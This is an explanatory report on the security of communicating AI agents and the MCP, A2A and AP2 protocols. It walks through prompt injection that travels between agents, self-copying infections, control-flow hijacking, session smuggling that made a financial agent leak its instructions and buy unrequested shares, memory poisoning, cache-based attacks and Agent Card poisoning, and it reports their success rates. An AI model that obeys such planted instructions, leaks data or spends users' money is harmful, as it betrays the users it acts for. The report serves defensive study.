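# Security risks when AI systems communicate, delegate and trade with one another

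## How do AI systems communicate and hand work to one another?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. It might search a database, edit a file or place an order in a shop. Early agents mostly worked alone, each for one user. Companies now link them, so that one agent can find another, pass it a task and act on the answer. Agents with different owners also react to one another in shops and markets. Some of the resulting security risks come from attackers, who can reach one agent through another. Others arise without an attacker, when agents that behave acceptably alone cause harm together. Which of these risks can occur depends a good deal on what the agents exchange and in what form.

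### Agents, principals and a single stream of text

Nearly all current agents run on a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces more text. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) breaks an agent down into the model, a memory, tools, a pattern of reasoning, and guardrails that constrain what the agent does. The model cannot book a room or move money by itself, so it uses tools, which are functions outside the model such as a web search or a payment call. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software executes it. According to Wibowo and Polyzos, an agent differs from older automation because the model chooses each step as the work goes along, instead of following a workflow the programmer fixed in advance.

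Every agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal (some security papers use the word for the agents themselves). An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, though Wibowo and Polyzos use the term more narrowly, for the code that keeps a single agent's loop running. Delegation means passing on a task together with some authority to carry it out. That authority needs watching, because an agent that could only quote a price can spend money once it has a stored card number.

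Language models receive instructions and data in the same sequence of text, and this property matters more than any other here. Before each step, software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the output of tools and any messages from other agents into one sequence, which the model then continues. Developers can label the parts and train a model to give some labels more weight than others, but the labels are also text in that sequence. A well-written database program keeps its commands separate from the records it stores, so text entered as a customer's surname cannot run as a command to delete a table. There is no such guarantee that a language model will treat a sentence in a hotel description as description rather than a command. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection, text placed in material a model reads that the model then follows as an instruction. Wibowo and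 Polyzos conclude that safeguards written into the prompt are not enough and that systems need checks outside the model.

### Messages, shared state and observed actions

Agents can affect one another through direct messages, through shared state and through actions that others observe.

A direct message has a sender and a recipient, as when one agent asks for a room in Lisbon and another replies with a price. The message passes through a known connection and software can log it, so anyone supervising the exchange at least knows where to look.

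Shared state is memory, files or message boards that several agents can read and write. In a coding pipeline, one agent may write a program, a second test it and a third review the changes, with most information passing through project files rather than conversation. Some of these files contain instructions for agents. AGENTS.md, for example, is a standard format for a software project's conventions and operating instructions. A note in shared memory can remain there for weeks before another agent reads it, and that agent may have no way of telling who wrote it. Wibowo and Polyzos therefore advise developers to treat every memory store as a trust boundary, meaning a point where information or authority passes between parties that should not automatically trust each other.

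AI systems can influence one another through actions that aren't addressed to anyone. When a shop posts a price or a trader places an order, any program watching can respond. Two pricing agents can shape each other's behaviour for months without exchanging a message, because each takes the other's price into account when making its next decision. A supervisor who sees all these actions may still struggle to interpret them, because a price rise that follows a rival's looks the same whether it reflects higher costs or an unspoken understanding.

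Older automated trading relied almost entirely on observed actions. An order to a stock exchange consists of fixed fields for the security, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the price. Traders could fool rival programs by placing orders they meant to cancel, but they couldn't redirect those programs with written instructions, because the programs didn't treat text as commands. The nearest equivalent was a program that scanned news headlines for keywords. The exchange also stood between traders, matching orders and recording which member firm had sent each one. Programs that respond to the same prices can still amplify one another's moves, but the damage was limited to what could be done through orders and prices. Agents built on language models can trade in the same way, and they can also send each other free text, often with no exchange in between.

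### What MCP and A2A carry

Two open standards now cover most organised traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) examines two further designs, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, and notes that most agent protocols proposed in early 2025 are still concepts.

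The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the AI application, and each client inside it handles a connection to a server. The server supplies tools for the model to call, "resources" (data to read) and "prompts" (templates for common jobs). A July 2026 release made the core of the protocol stateless, so each request now carries everything the server needs to answer it.

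*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four objects on which A2A is built. An Agent Card is a published description of an agent's identity, skills and address. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state, and an artifact is the task's output. The design assumes that the delegating agent cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

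*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026), an account from the cloud data firm Eon, shows why a company would want this. Eon runs an assistant in which a root agent routes questions to specialist agents. About twenty of these run in the same piece of software, and Schifter reports that plain function calls separate them well enough. Three had to run separately. One holds production credentials that the assistant should not have, another follows a different release schedule, and the third is any agent that a customer's own team may have built and wants to connect. Eon can call a customer's agent but cannot import its code, so both sides need a shared interface contract that neither wrote specifically for the other.

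Schifter distinguishes MCP from A2A by which side interprets the data. An MCP server returns rows from a table for the caller to interpret, while a remote agent reached through A2A decides for itself which tables to combine and what "active customer" means. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes agents that use both protocols, with A2A for communicating with each other and MCP for using their own tools.

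### Booking a hotel, step by step

The A2A Project's *What is A2A?* uses the common example of a person who asks an assistant to plan a trip abroad, which requires separate agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency. For the hotel, the traveller might want three nights in Lisbon for no more than €450. She is the principal, and her assistant has access to her calendar and limited permission to spend money.

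The assistant first needs to find a hotel agent. A2A has no standard registry, so the address has to come from a curated catalogue, the assistant's configuration, or a web domain it already has. Any client can fetch the Agent Card from a fixed path on that domain. The card lists the agent's skills with sample requests, the addresses where it accepts work, and the type of login it requires. The model usually matches requests to agents, so the card's text goes into the model's input. At Eon, the software builds the orchestrator's tool description directly from the card, so an agent's description of itself determines when it gets work. For this reason, the second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) advises clients to treat the card as untrusted input. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it, but it cannot show whether the key holder is a trustworthy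 hotel.

Next the assistant logs in and sends a message with the dates, the city and the price limit. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the hotel's server reply at once with a simple message or open a task. The task starts as submitted, moves to working, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause for more input or for authorisation. The assistant can follow progress by asking repeatedly, holding a connection open for live updates, or registering a web address where the hotel's server will post them.

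Outsiders cannot see what the hotel agent does in the meantime. It probably uses MCP to query a booking system and a pricing tool. The MCP specification requires hosts to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, and to treat descriptions of what a tool does as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce either rule. The "user" in the consent rule is whoever operates the hotel's agent; the traveller is not a party to the connection. Suppose two rooms fit and the cheaper one is non-refundable. The hotel agent pauses the task for input, and the assistant either answers from its instructions or asks the traveller.

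The hotel agent returns its result as an artifact containing a hotel, a price and cancellation terms. The core protocol doesn't require it to include the source or age of the price. At Eon, business figures such as a count of last week's successful tasks would arrive as bare text, and the orchestrator would repeat them as fact. The company therefore wrote an extension that sends the underlying query, the source tables and their freshness with the answer. Remote errors also often arrived as events with no text. The software dropped these empty events, and the orchestrator answered from whatever information it already had, all without an attacker being involved. If the same failure happened during a hotel booking, a traveller might be told about a room that nobody had reserved.

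Payment runs in a separate layer alongside A2A. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google Cloud and PayPal are developing for agent shopping, supplies the authorisation to pay. The hotel agent can pause the task for authorisation, and the assistant can then approve within its limit, refuse, or pass the request to the traveller. Ghumare draws two rules from the A2A specification. First, credentials should travel over a separate channel, because every agent in a chain can read a credential passed along it. Second, pausing the task does not grant any authorisation, and a credential supplied for one pause does not cover later messages on the same task. Once the payment clears, the hotel agent marks the task completed.

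Trust boundaries lie at six points along this route.

| Where | What crosses | Carried by | What the receiving side cannot take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to assistant | The request, a spending limit, access to accounts | The assistant's own app | That the instructions cover every case that will come up |
| Agent Card to assistant | A description and an address | A2A | That the hotel published it, and that the text only describes |
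| Assistant to hotel agent | Dates, price limit, personal details | A2A | That the caller acts for a real customer and within her wishes |
| Hotel agent and its tools | Queries, records, tool descriptions | MCP | That a tool does what its description states |
| Hotel agent to assistant | The offer or confirmation | A2A | That the price is current and the room exists |
| Assistant to payment service | Authorisation to charge | AP2 or another payment system | That the traveller agreed to this amount and this seller |

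### Where agents use these links in 2026

The published figures measure interest and availability much better than use. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reported over 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. These figures don't count users, since automated build systems may download the same package each time they assemble a program. MCP also mainly links agents to tools, so even an exact count of its users would not show how many agents hand work to other agents.

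A2A's adoption is usually measured by counting its supporters. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 organisations in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year before, and 22,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. A week later, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reported over 100 supporting companies. Both counts can be true, but "support" is a loose term, and an organisation can declare support without running any agents. The Linux Foundation also reports production deployments in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but doesn't say how many there are or how many tasks they handle.

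The clearest case of real use is in office and business software. Eon's assistant works across customer records, support tickets and call transcripts. Schifter describes its faults in enough detail to be credible, but this is one company's account, and only a few of Eon's agents are reached through A2A. The large cloud platforms have built in support for the protocol. Microsoft (2026), for example, lets a firm open an internal agent to other teams or outside partners with a few lines of hosting code. Such links are therefore easy to create, but it is unclear how many firms have created them.

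The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, and agents inside apps. Celia can give an app's agent a long-running task or operate the app's interface through that agent. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with assistants from Huawei and other phone makers so that users can start messages and calls by asking the assistant. The foundation hosts A2A, so it has an interest in promoting it, and it gives no user numbers. This report relies on the foundation's account in describing Huawei's link as deployed and WeChat's as under way.

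Agent-to-agent shopping is at an earlier stage. The Linux Foundation says more than 60 payments and finance organisations back AP2, but neither foundation reports purchase volumes, so it seems safest to class it as a pilot.

Neither foundation's list of industries includes coding, probably more because of how coding products work than because they are rare. These products usually run their agents inside one company's software, where the agents share files and need no public protocol, so counts of A2A supporters don't include them. Trading systems that split the roles of analyst, risk manager and trader among several language-model agents appear mostly in research, where they are tested on historical or simulated prices. The Linux Foundation's list includes "financial services", which could mean anything from customer support to placing orders.

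## How does a malicious instruction travel from one agent to another?

An instruction planted in a web page can affect an agent that never opens the page. For this to happen, one agent has to read the instruction and repeat it in a message, task or shared file, and a second agent has to act on it. The second agent may see what looks like routine work from another agent, and it may have permissions that the first lacks.

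### Where an attacker starts

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, sorts attackers into four starting positions. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page, an email or a hotel listing. A user-level attacker works through an authorised account and types requests like any other customer. A member attacker controls at least one participating agent, perhaps by running the hotel agent that a traveller's assistant contacts. An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the coordinator that assigns tasks, the store that holds their memory, the router that carries their messages or the software that monitors them.

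An attacker's starting position only roughly predicts the damage an attack can do. Someone who posts a false hotel review has no access to the traveller's card, but the review may reach an agent that does. A member attacker may be able to write to shared memory in one system but only answer direct questions in another. Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what an attacker can change as well as where the attacker starts. They also note that many experiments keep the same agents and connections for a whole run, whereas real systems may create new agents and reroute messages partway through.

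When a team of agents obeys a planted instruction, a single agent given the same text might have obeyed it too. To show that passing messages between agents increased the risk, researchers need to remove or change the interaction and compare the results.

### How a stranger's text becomes a colleague's task

Suppose the traveller booking a room in Lisbon uses an assistant made up of three agents: one reads reviews, one plans the trip, and one makes bookings with her stored card. A review contains an instruction for AI readers to use a particular booking site. The first agent receives the review as the output of a web tool, and its developer may have labelled such output as untrusted and trained the model to ignore instructions in it. If that protection fails once, the agent may write in its report that bookings should go through the site. The planner receives the report from another agent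 in the assistant, not from a web tool, and turns the recommendation into a task. The booking agent then receives the task from the planner, whose tasks it is designed to carry out.

The booking agent receives an assignment in the planner's words and under the planner's name, without the review itself or any sign that a stranger supplied the idea. A summary tends to drop the odd tone or formatting that might have exposed the original as malicious, along with any label marking it as outside content. Losing that label matters a great deal because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text.

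Each step can also pass a check when viewed on its own. Yang and colleagues show this with CFH-Hard, a set of test attacks in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can write code or send email. The system may be right to admit the content, the intermediate task may look reasonable, and the last agent may have permission to do what the agent before it asks. The violation becomes clear only when someone follows the instruction's provenance, the record of where it came from, along the whole chain. Security engineers call the last agent a confused deputy because someone who lacks its legitimate permissions has induced it to use them.

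The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to systems that treat messages between agents as trusted reasoning by default. This design is understandable, because an orchestrator that checked every report from its own subagents would lose much of the benefit of having them.

### Instructions that copy themselves

In the hotel example, the attack depends on the first agent repeating the planted sentence in some form, which it may not do. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes text that makes repetition more likely by including an instruction for each agent to copy it to the next. The text also assigns jobs based on each agent's tools and carries a note that agents add information to along the way. In the paper's data-theft test, an agent that reads documents passes the text to one with database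 access, which adds private records to the note. A third agent then writes code to send the records out.

Lee and Tiwari ran the attack on a simulated application. Its first agent read emails, PDFs or web pages, and later agents worked as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. All the agents used either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers wrote 120 user requests and paired them with attacks to make 360 test cases for scams, malicious links and manipulated content. For comparison, they also built a simpler attack that told the first agent to pass on an instruction but not to copy the whole text.

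Where all agents shared the full message history, the self-copying attack had a 13.92% higher success rate than the simpler one with GPT-4o and was 209% more effective with GPT-3.5. The exception was data theft, where the simpler attack did better by an average of 8.48% as the number of agents grew, probably because copying gave each agent one more thing to get right. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, since a single agent that failed to pass the text on broke the chain. The simpler attack struggled to get past two agents. These relative figures are good evidence that copying helps an attack travel, but they don't show how often a particular system would fail.

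GPT-4o, the stronger model, was easier to infect overall than GPT-3.5. Of the self-copying attacks that failed against GPT-4o, 66% failed because the model ignored them, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed because the model took no action or made an error. These percentages cover only failed attacks, so they don't measure how often each model resists, though Lee and Tiwari take them as a sign that GPT-4o is better at recognising attacks. They do suggest that GPT-3.5 was safer partly because it was less able to carry out malicious instructions, a protection that a more capable model loses.

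### Changing which agent runs next

An attacker can also interfere with how the system coordinates its agents, without disrupting their ordinary work. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes this as control-flow hijacking. An orchestrator relies on reports about whether a subtask succeeded, what went wrong and what is needed next. If planted content gets into those reports, the orchestrator may call an agent with powerful tools as though this were the normal next step.

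The user here is a victim who asked for something routine involving a web page or a local file. The agent that reads the content may do its own job faithfully and still pass on the false coordination data by accurately reporting what it read. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* reports that hijacking succeeded where earlier attacks had failed against the same models and frameworks. This is its most useful finding for developers, because it means that a model's resistance to ordinary prompt injection is poor evidence that the surrounding system is safe.

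Lee and Tiwari tested models that are now several generations old, so their results can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The more recent *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes of attack on a six-agent system designed to resemble one in production. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's architecture cut this to 4.2%. That overall rate could include one route that works far more often than the rest. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, a 4.2% success rate would give them about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries.

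### A remote agent that keeps the conversation going

A malicious agent can change its wording in response to what another agent does, which a planted web page cannot do. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research group, demonstrated this over A2A with an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The client was a financial assistant with access to a customer's portfolio and a tool for buying shares. It delegated a request for market news to a remote research assistant, which the researchers had made malicious.

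In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions before returning the news summary. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually disclosed the customer's earlier conversation, its own system instructions, and the names and input formats of its tools. In the second demonstration, the research assistant sent extra processing requirements partway through the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the customer had not requested. The second attack relies on the attacker already knowing which tools the financial assistant has, which the first attack could reveal.

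The attack works because both agents keep the context of the session. Each question can build on the last answer, so a request that would look strange on its own may seem to follow from the discussion. A2A allows follow-up questions because agents need them for tasks such as booking a hotel, so Unit 42 does not describe the attack as a flaw in A2A. It expects the same problem in any protocol that keeps earlier turns in context, but considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

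The customer would probably notice nothing until the shares appeared in the account, because an ordinary chat window would usually show only the final news summary. Unit 42's developer screen displayed every intermediate exchange. The group reports two successful demonstrations but no success rate over many trials, and it had not seen the technique used in a real attack. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work against a well-designed client.

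### How far an infection spreads

In a pipeline, a malicious instruction can only move along the links the developer has built. Lee and Tiwari also tested their malicious instruction in a simulated town, where agents met in random pairs and talked. Starting from one compromised agent, it reached every agent by turn 4.7 in a town of ten and by turn 6.3 in a town of twenty. The number of infected agents rose quickly at first, then levelled off as fewer uninfected agents remained.

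Gu, Zheng and colleagues derived an equation for this kind of spread in *Agent Smith* (2024). Each of their agents used a model that read text and images, and kept an album of recently seen pictures. In each round, half the agents asked questions and the other half answered. A questioner chose a picture from its album and sent it with the question, and the answerer stored a copy. To attack the system, the researchers altered one picture so that agents would tend to choose it whatever the topic and then produce a harmful output.

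Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture. Let β be the chance that a questioner carrying it passes it to a partner without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. A pair can produce a new carrier only if the questioner has the picture and the answerer does not, which happens with probability c(1 − c). Transmission then succeeds with probability β. There are half as many pairs as agents, so new infections add βc(1 − c)/2 to the share each round while recoveries subtract γc. For a large population this gives:

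dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

If β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the share of agents with the picture, c, at first grows by about 0.4c − 0.1c per round, or 30% of its current size, because nearly every questioner with the picture meets a partner without it. At that rate, the share doubles roughly every 2.3 rounds. Growth slows as more questioners meet partners that already have the picture, and it stops at c = 75%, when 0.4(1 − c) equals 0.1. Individual agents continue to lose the picture and catch it again, but the share stays at that level. In general, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

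If β is at most 2γ, agents lose the picture at least as fast as they can pass it on, and the infection dies out. The factor of two is there because only half the agents can transmit in any round. With β at 0.8, a defender would have to either raise γ from 0.1 to 0.4, so that 40% of carriers recovered each round, or keep γ at 0.1 and cut β to 0.2.

An agent can carry the picture without behaving harmfully. Gu and colleagues use α for the chance that a carrier shows harmful behaviour in a given round, so the share they count as infected is αc. In the example, this is 75% only if α equals 1. In their failed attacks, the picture continued to spread rapidly but α dropped, so many agents carried it without producing the exact harmful output.

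A larger population gives limited protection because the time the picture takes to spread grows with the logarithm of the population. At the same rates, if one agent in a population of a thousand starts with the picture, half would carry it after about 24 rounds. In a population of a million, this would take about 47 rounds.

The simulation results broadly match the equation. With 256 agents running LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, nearly all were behaving harmfully by round 24. Albums discard their oldest picture when full, so a smaller album should raise γ. In one setting, cutting the album from ten pictures to two lowered the share of agents behaving harmfully at round 16 from 78% to 54%. Gu and colleagues also ran a million agents and reported that almost all became infected within 32 rounds, but they started that run with 1,024 infected agents to save computing time. By their formula,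 starting with one would have added about 14 rounds, even with perfect transmission.

The attack depended heavily on the altered picture, which the researchers had optimised against the models the agents used. Ordinary text injection infected no agents in the same environment. It did spread in Lee and Tiwari's experiments, but they used GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5 is a much weaker model and may have been unable to follow and reproduce the instruction. Each result applies to the particular combination of model and attack tested.

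The equation leaves out several things that matter in real systems. It assumes that agents meet at random, but business agents usually communicate along fixed routes, often through an orchestrator. An infection that reaches the orchestrator can spread almost anywhere, while one at the end of a pipeline may spread no further. The equation also assumes that infection passes only from questioner to answerer and that β and γ stay constant, although Gu and colleagues acknowledge that both may change from round to round. It doesn't include immunity, so the picture can reinfect agents as soon as they recover.

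It also describes the average course of an infection in a large population, but chance matters much more when there is only one carrier. If infections and recoveries are random events at the rates in the example, an outbreak from a single carrier would die out about a quarter of the time (0.1 divided by 0.4), even though β is well above the threshold.

Most importantly for security, the equation counts every agent equally. One infected agent with payment credentials may do more harm than a hundred that can only chat. A system that held infections to 5% of its agents could still suffer a serious loss if the infected agents included one that can make payments.

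### Attacks that remain in shared memory

The equation also assumes that an agent can catch the infection only from another agent. In a system with shared memory, an agent may also pick up the instruction from a file. Suppose a coding agent reads a malicious web page on Monday and copies part of it, including the instruction, into a project note. On Tuesday someone finds the page and takes it down, and an administrator resets the agent. The note remains, and on Thursday a testing agent opens it and follows the instruction. By then a planning agent may have reworded the instruction and added it to a task list.

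Yang and colleagues describe several places where a malicious instruction's influence can persist, including agents' memories, summaries, plans and conversation histories, and files derived from them. It can also persist in new agents, which may inherit stored information or permissions from the agent that created them. Searching for the original wording would find exact copies but could miss a summary that preserves only the instruction's meaning. To remove the influence fully, an administrator would need a record of which files came from which sources, and many systems may not have one.

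The way a memory system chooses what to retrieve can help an infection spread. In Lee and Tiwari's town, each agent retrieved three memories at a time, ranked by relevance, importance (which a model rated from 1 to 10) and how recently the agent had last used them. GPT-4o gave the infectious text an average importance of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. When the researchers added wording that influenced the rating, the average rose to 10 and the infection spread. Each retrieval also raised the memory's recency score, making it more likely to be retrieved again.

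Those agents had private memories, so the experiment doesn't directly test a shared store. The same ranking method could be more dangerous in a shared store, because one highly rated entry would be available to every agent that searched it. A simple queue, such as the albums in *Agent Smith*, at least drops old material whatever it contains, though it also loses information the agents may need.

An attacker may also plant malicious content in an agent's memory and wait. Jing and colleagues cite Trojan Hippo, a 2026 study by Das and others in which an attacker later uses poisoned memory to steal data or take control. Because of the delay, an investigator who examines only the session in which the data leaked may find no malicious message. Jing and colleagues conclude that undoing such an attack is much harder with many agents than with one. Yang and colleagues found far fewer studies of recovery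 than of how attacks spread, especially for cases where memories, files or newly created agents remain after the first compromise.

### When agents exchange internal states instead of text

The attacks described so far leave text that a person could in principle read. Researchers are now developing systems in which agents pass each other parts of a model's internal calculations. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each piece of text in a key-value cache, which it consults when it writes. One agent can give its cache to another, which then doesn't need to read the same text. If the agents use different models, software called a mapper translates the numbers.

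The main attraction of passing a cache between agents is speed. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, cite an NVIDIA design that cut reading time by a factor of 2.7 to 25 while keeping 73% to 98% of the receiving model's accuracy. They also tested what happens to defences against prompt injection, using a main agent that ran Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small open model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. A subagent running a smaller, undefended Llama model read the outside content and passed back its cache.

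When the hardened model read the content itself, it followed 0.4% of the planted instructions in the main test. When it received the subagent's cache instead, it followed between 26.2% and 29.7% through four mappers with their default training, and 44.2% through the worst of the eight mappers tested. The planted instructions were the same in both conditions. This is the kind of comparison Yang and colleagues ask for, and it is good evidence that the handoff caused the increase.

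In a further test, Baser and colleagues removed the mapper and had the undefended version of the 8B model read the content, then passed its cache to the hardened version. The hardened model followed 31.9% of the instructions, close to the 34.7% that the undefended model followed on its own. Most of the hardened model's protection therefore comes from how it reads text, and is lost when another model does the reading. One mapper appeared safe, with a rate of only 1.9%, mainly because the main agent often refused the whole request.

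All of these are small open models, and the injection test used just one combination of subagent and main agent, so the percentages may not hold for larger commercial systems. The underlying problem is probably more general. A company might put its best-defended model in charge and save money by using a cheap one to read web pages, but the attacker's text then reaches the weakest model first.

An attacker with access to the agents' internal states could attack them without planting any text. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied four Qwen3-4B agents that worked as planner, critic, refiner and judge and passed caches of their internal states to one another. The researchers compared the states in normal runs with those in runs under a text attack, then used the difference to alter the states in new, clean runs. The prompts and messages in these new runs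 contained no malicious text, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 87% to as low as 2.7%. On a multiple-choice science test it fell from 91% to zero, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the change steered the agents towards wrong answers rather than just scrambling their work.

Those are the strongest results from a search over many settings, and simpler versions of the method sometimes had no effect. The attacker also needs access to the system's internals, for example through a compromised server or a third-party component that handles the caches. Someone with that access, an "infrastructure attacker" in Yang and colleagues' terms, would often have easier ways to do damage. Wang and colleagues measured only wrong answers and did not test whether the method could steal data or misuse tools.

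## Can an agent know which other agent it is dealing with?

When Unit 42's financial assistant bought shares that nobody had ordered, it was dealing with the research assistant it had meant to contact. A perfect identity check would have confirmed the research assistant's identity but would not have prevented the purchase. An identity check could help in other attacks, where the client reaches the wrong agent.

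Before sending a hotel agent a card number, the traveller's assistant might want to know whether it is the same agent that handled last month's booking, which company runs it, whether it can really book rooms at this hotel, and whether it will charge the agreed price and keep the card number private. Ordinary security tools are fairly good at establishing the first two but hardly help with the last two.

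### What encryption, signatures and registries can show

A2A connections use the same encryption as ordinary websites. The server presents a certificate from a recognised authority, which confirms that the server's operator controls a particular domain name. The assistant can then confirm which domain it has reached and that outsiders can't read the exchange. It can't tell from the certificate whether the hotel owns the domain, because anyone can register a similar name and obtain a valid certificate for it.

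Only the holder of a secret key can use it to sign a document digitally, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the same key signed last month's Agent Card and this month's, whoever controls the key approved both. The agent itself may still have changed, because its operator can replace the model, the instructions and the tools without editing the card. A signature identifies a company only if the client already has a reliable record of which company holds the key.

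A registry is a third-party catalogue of agents. Its operator can check company documents, test agents' skills and remove agents after complaints. How much a listing proves depends on which of these the operator does.

| Question | Encryption with a certificate | Signed Agent Card | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the same agent as before? | Shows the same domain | Shows the same key holder | Can keep a history |
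| Who runs it? | Only as far as the domain name reveals | Yes, if the client knows whose key it is | Yes, if the registry checks |
| Can it do what it claims? | No | No, the signature covers the claim but not its truth | Only if someone tests it |
| Will it behave? | No | No | Past conduct at best |

### Where a forger can step in

The first opportunity to impersonate an agent comes when it publishes its card. The Agentic AI Foundation describes look-alike cards, which copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address where clients send work. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for users of a framework for building agents, says that an attacker who substitutes a card can also remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

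How hard it is to supply a false card depends on how clients find the card. To replace a card on the hotel's domain, a forger has to take over the domain or interfere with the connection. If clients use a catalogue, the forger may only need to get a false card listed there. Clients also keep copies of cards to avoid fetching them repeatedly, so a false card can remain in use after the hotel has corrected the original.

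A genuine card can still mislead a client that is choosing an agent. An operator can win work by overstating what its agent does, and the description can also carry a prompt injection. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates such an injection on a travel-booking system, where malicious text in a remote agent's card influenced the plan that the host agent's model drew up. The host then sent the full booking, including the traveller's name, itinerary and payment card details, to an outside address given in the card. The demonstration shows that the attack can work but does not measure how often it would, and Keysight has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells software that simulates the attack. A signature would not have helped if the attacker had signed the card. The attacker's agent may not even need to be chosen, because the card's text reaches the model while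 the client is still comparing candidates.

Once the client opens a task, the hotel agent has to verify the client's identity. The client normally proves it with a token, a string of characters it obtained beforehand. Anyone who steals the token can pose as the client, and Anbiaee and colleagues point out that A2A sets no strict expiry time for tokens used in sensitive operations. A valid token also doesn't show that a real traveller wants the room. The client may choose the web address where it receives updates. A malicious client can give an address inside the hotel's own network, which makes the hotel's server send requests to machines that outsiders cannot reach.

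The client faces a similar problem when results come back. Anyone who learns the address where it receives updates can try to post a false notice that the task is complete. Credentials attached to each notice can prevent that, but they don't protect against an attacker who already sits behind the right agent or tool and changes its output, because the altered result still arrives over the right connection with the right credentials. Anbiaee and colleagues list this kind of tampering as a risk for both MCP and A2A.

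The A2A Project's v1.0 specification has rules for each of these stages, but several of the most useful checks are not compulsory.

| Stage | What v1.0 requires | What v1.0 recommends or permits |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a card | The server makes a card available | It permits the publisher to sign the card |
| Choosing an agent | A client that checks signatures rejects expired and revoked keys | It recommends verifying at least one signature before trusting a card |
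| Opening a task | Production systems encrypt traffic, and the server checks the caller's identity and permissions on every request | It recommends that the client check the server's certificate and that the server limit the rate of requests |
| Returning results | The client validates the credentials on each notification | It recommends checking that the task is one the client created |

The rule on opening a task looks odd, since a client that encrypts its traffic without checking the certificate may still be connected to an impostor. Most web software checks certificates by default, so this matters mainly where a developer has turned the check off. In AG2, by contrast, servers sign their cards and clients verify the signatures only if their developers set this up. A hotel could sign every card it publishes and get no benefit with clients that don't verify the signatures.

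### Attacks on working A2A systems

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested six attacks on running A2A software. It divides the risks into two classes. In supply-chain manipulation, an attacker tampers with something the system obtains from others. Protocol-logic weaknesses let an attacker misuse the protocol's own procedures. The six attacks cover discovery, task assignment and the exchange of finished work. Some expose private information, while others corrupt the work or make a service unavailable.

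Li and colleagues attacked the A2A Project's official demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance. They paired the attacks with harmless tasks, because a system that refuses every request would otherwise look perfectly secure. Several attacks succeeded every time, and the attacks consistently got past the default safeguards.

Demonstration systems are meant to show developers how a protocol works, and a bank would presumably add protections before using one, so the success rates don't carry over to production systems. They are still strong evidence that following the protocol and accepting the defaults does not make a system safe. This matters because developers often start from sample code.

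Later benchmarks address some of these limits. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) runs matched pairs of tasks with the same model, tools and connections, so that any difference in outcome comes from the protocol objects a participant controls, such as its card. It also describes AIP-Bench, which examined commercial agent platforms and demonstrated a multi-stage payment hijack with consequences that outsiders could verify. Weaknesses of this kind therefore affect commercial platforms as well as sample code.

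### Twelve risks in four protocols

Anbiaee and colleagues compared A2A and MCP with Agora, in which agents negotiate how to communicate by exchanging documents, and with the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives each agent an identifier linked to a cryptographic key. They assessed twelve risks over the life of a system.

Four of the risks arise when an agent or tool joins: weak identity checks, registration files that anyone can alter, names that are not unique, and no security policy for newcomers. During operation, the risks are missing proof of who supplied a component, leaks of shared information, excessive privileges, and no limit on the volume of requests. After an update, old credentials may still work, someone may reinstall a vulnerable version, the update itself may be unverified, and the components a system depends on may become inconsistent with one another.

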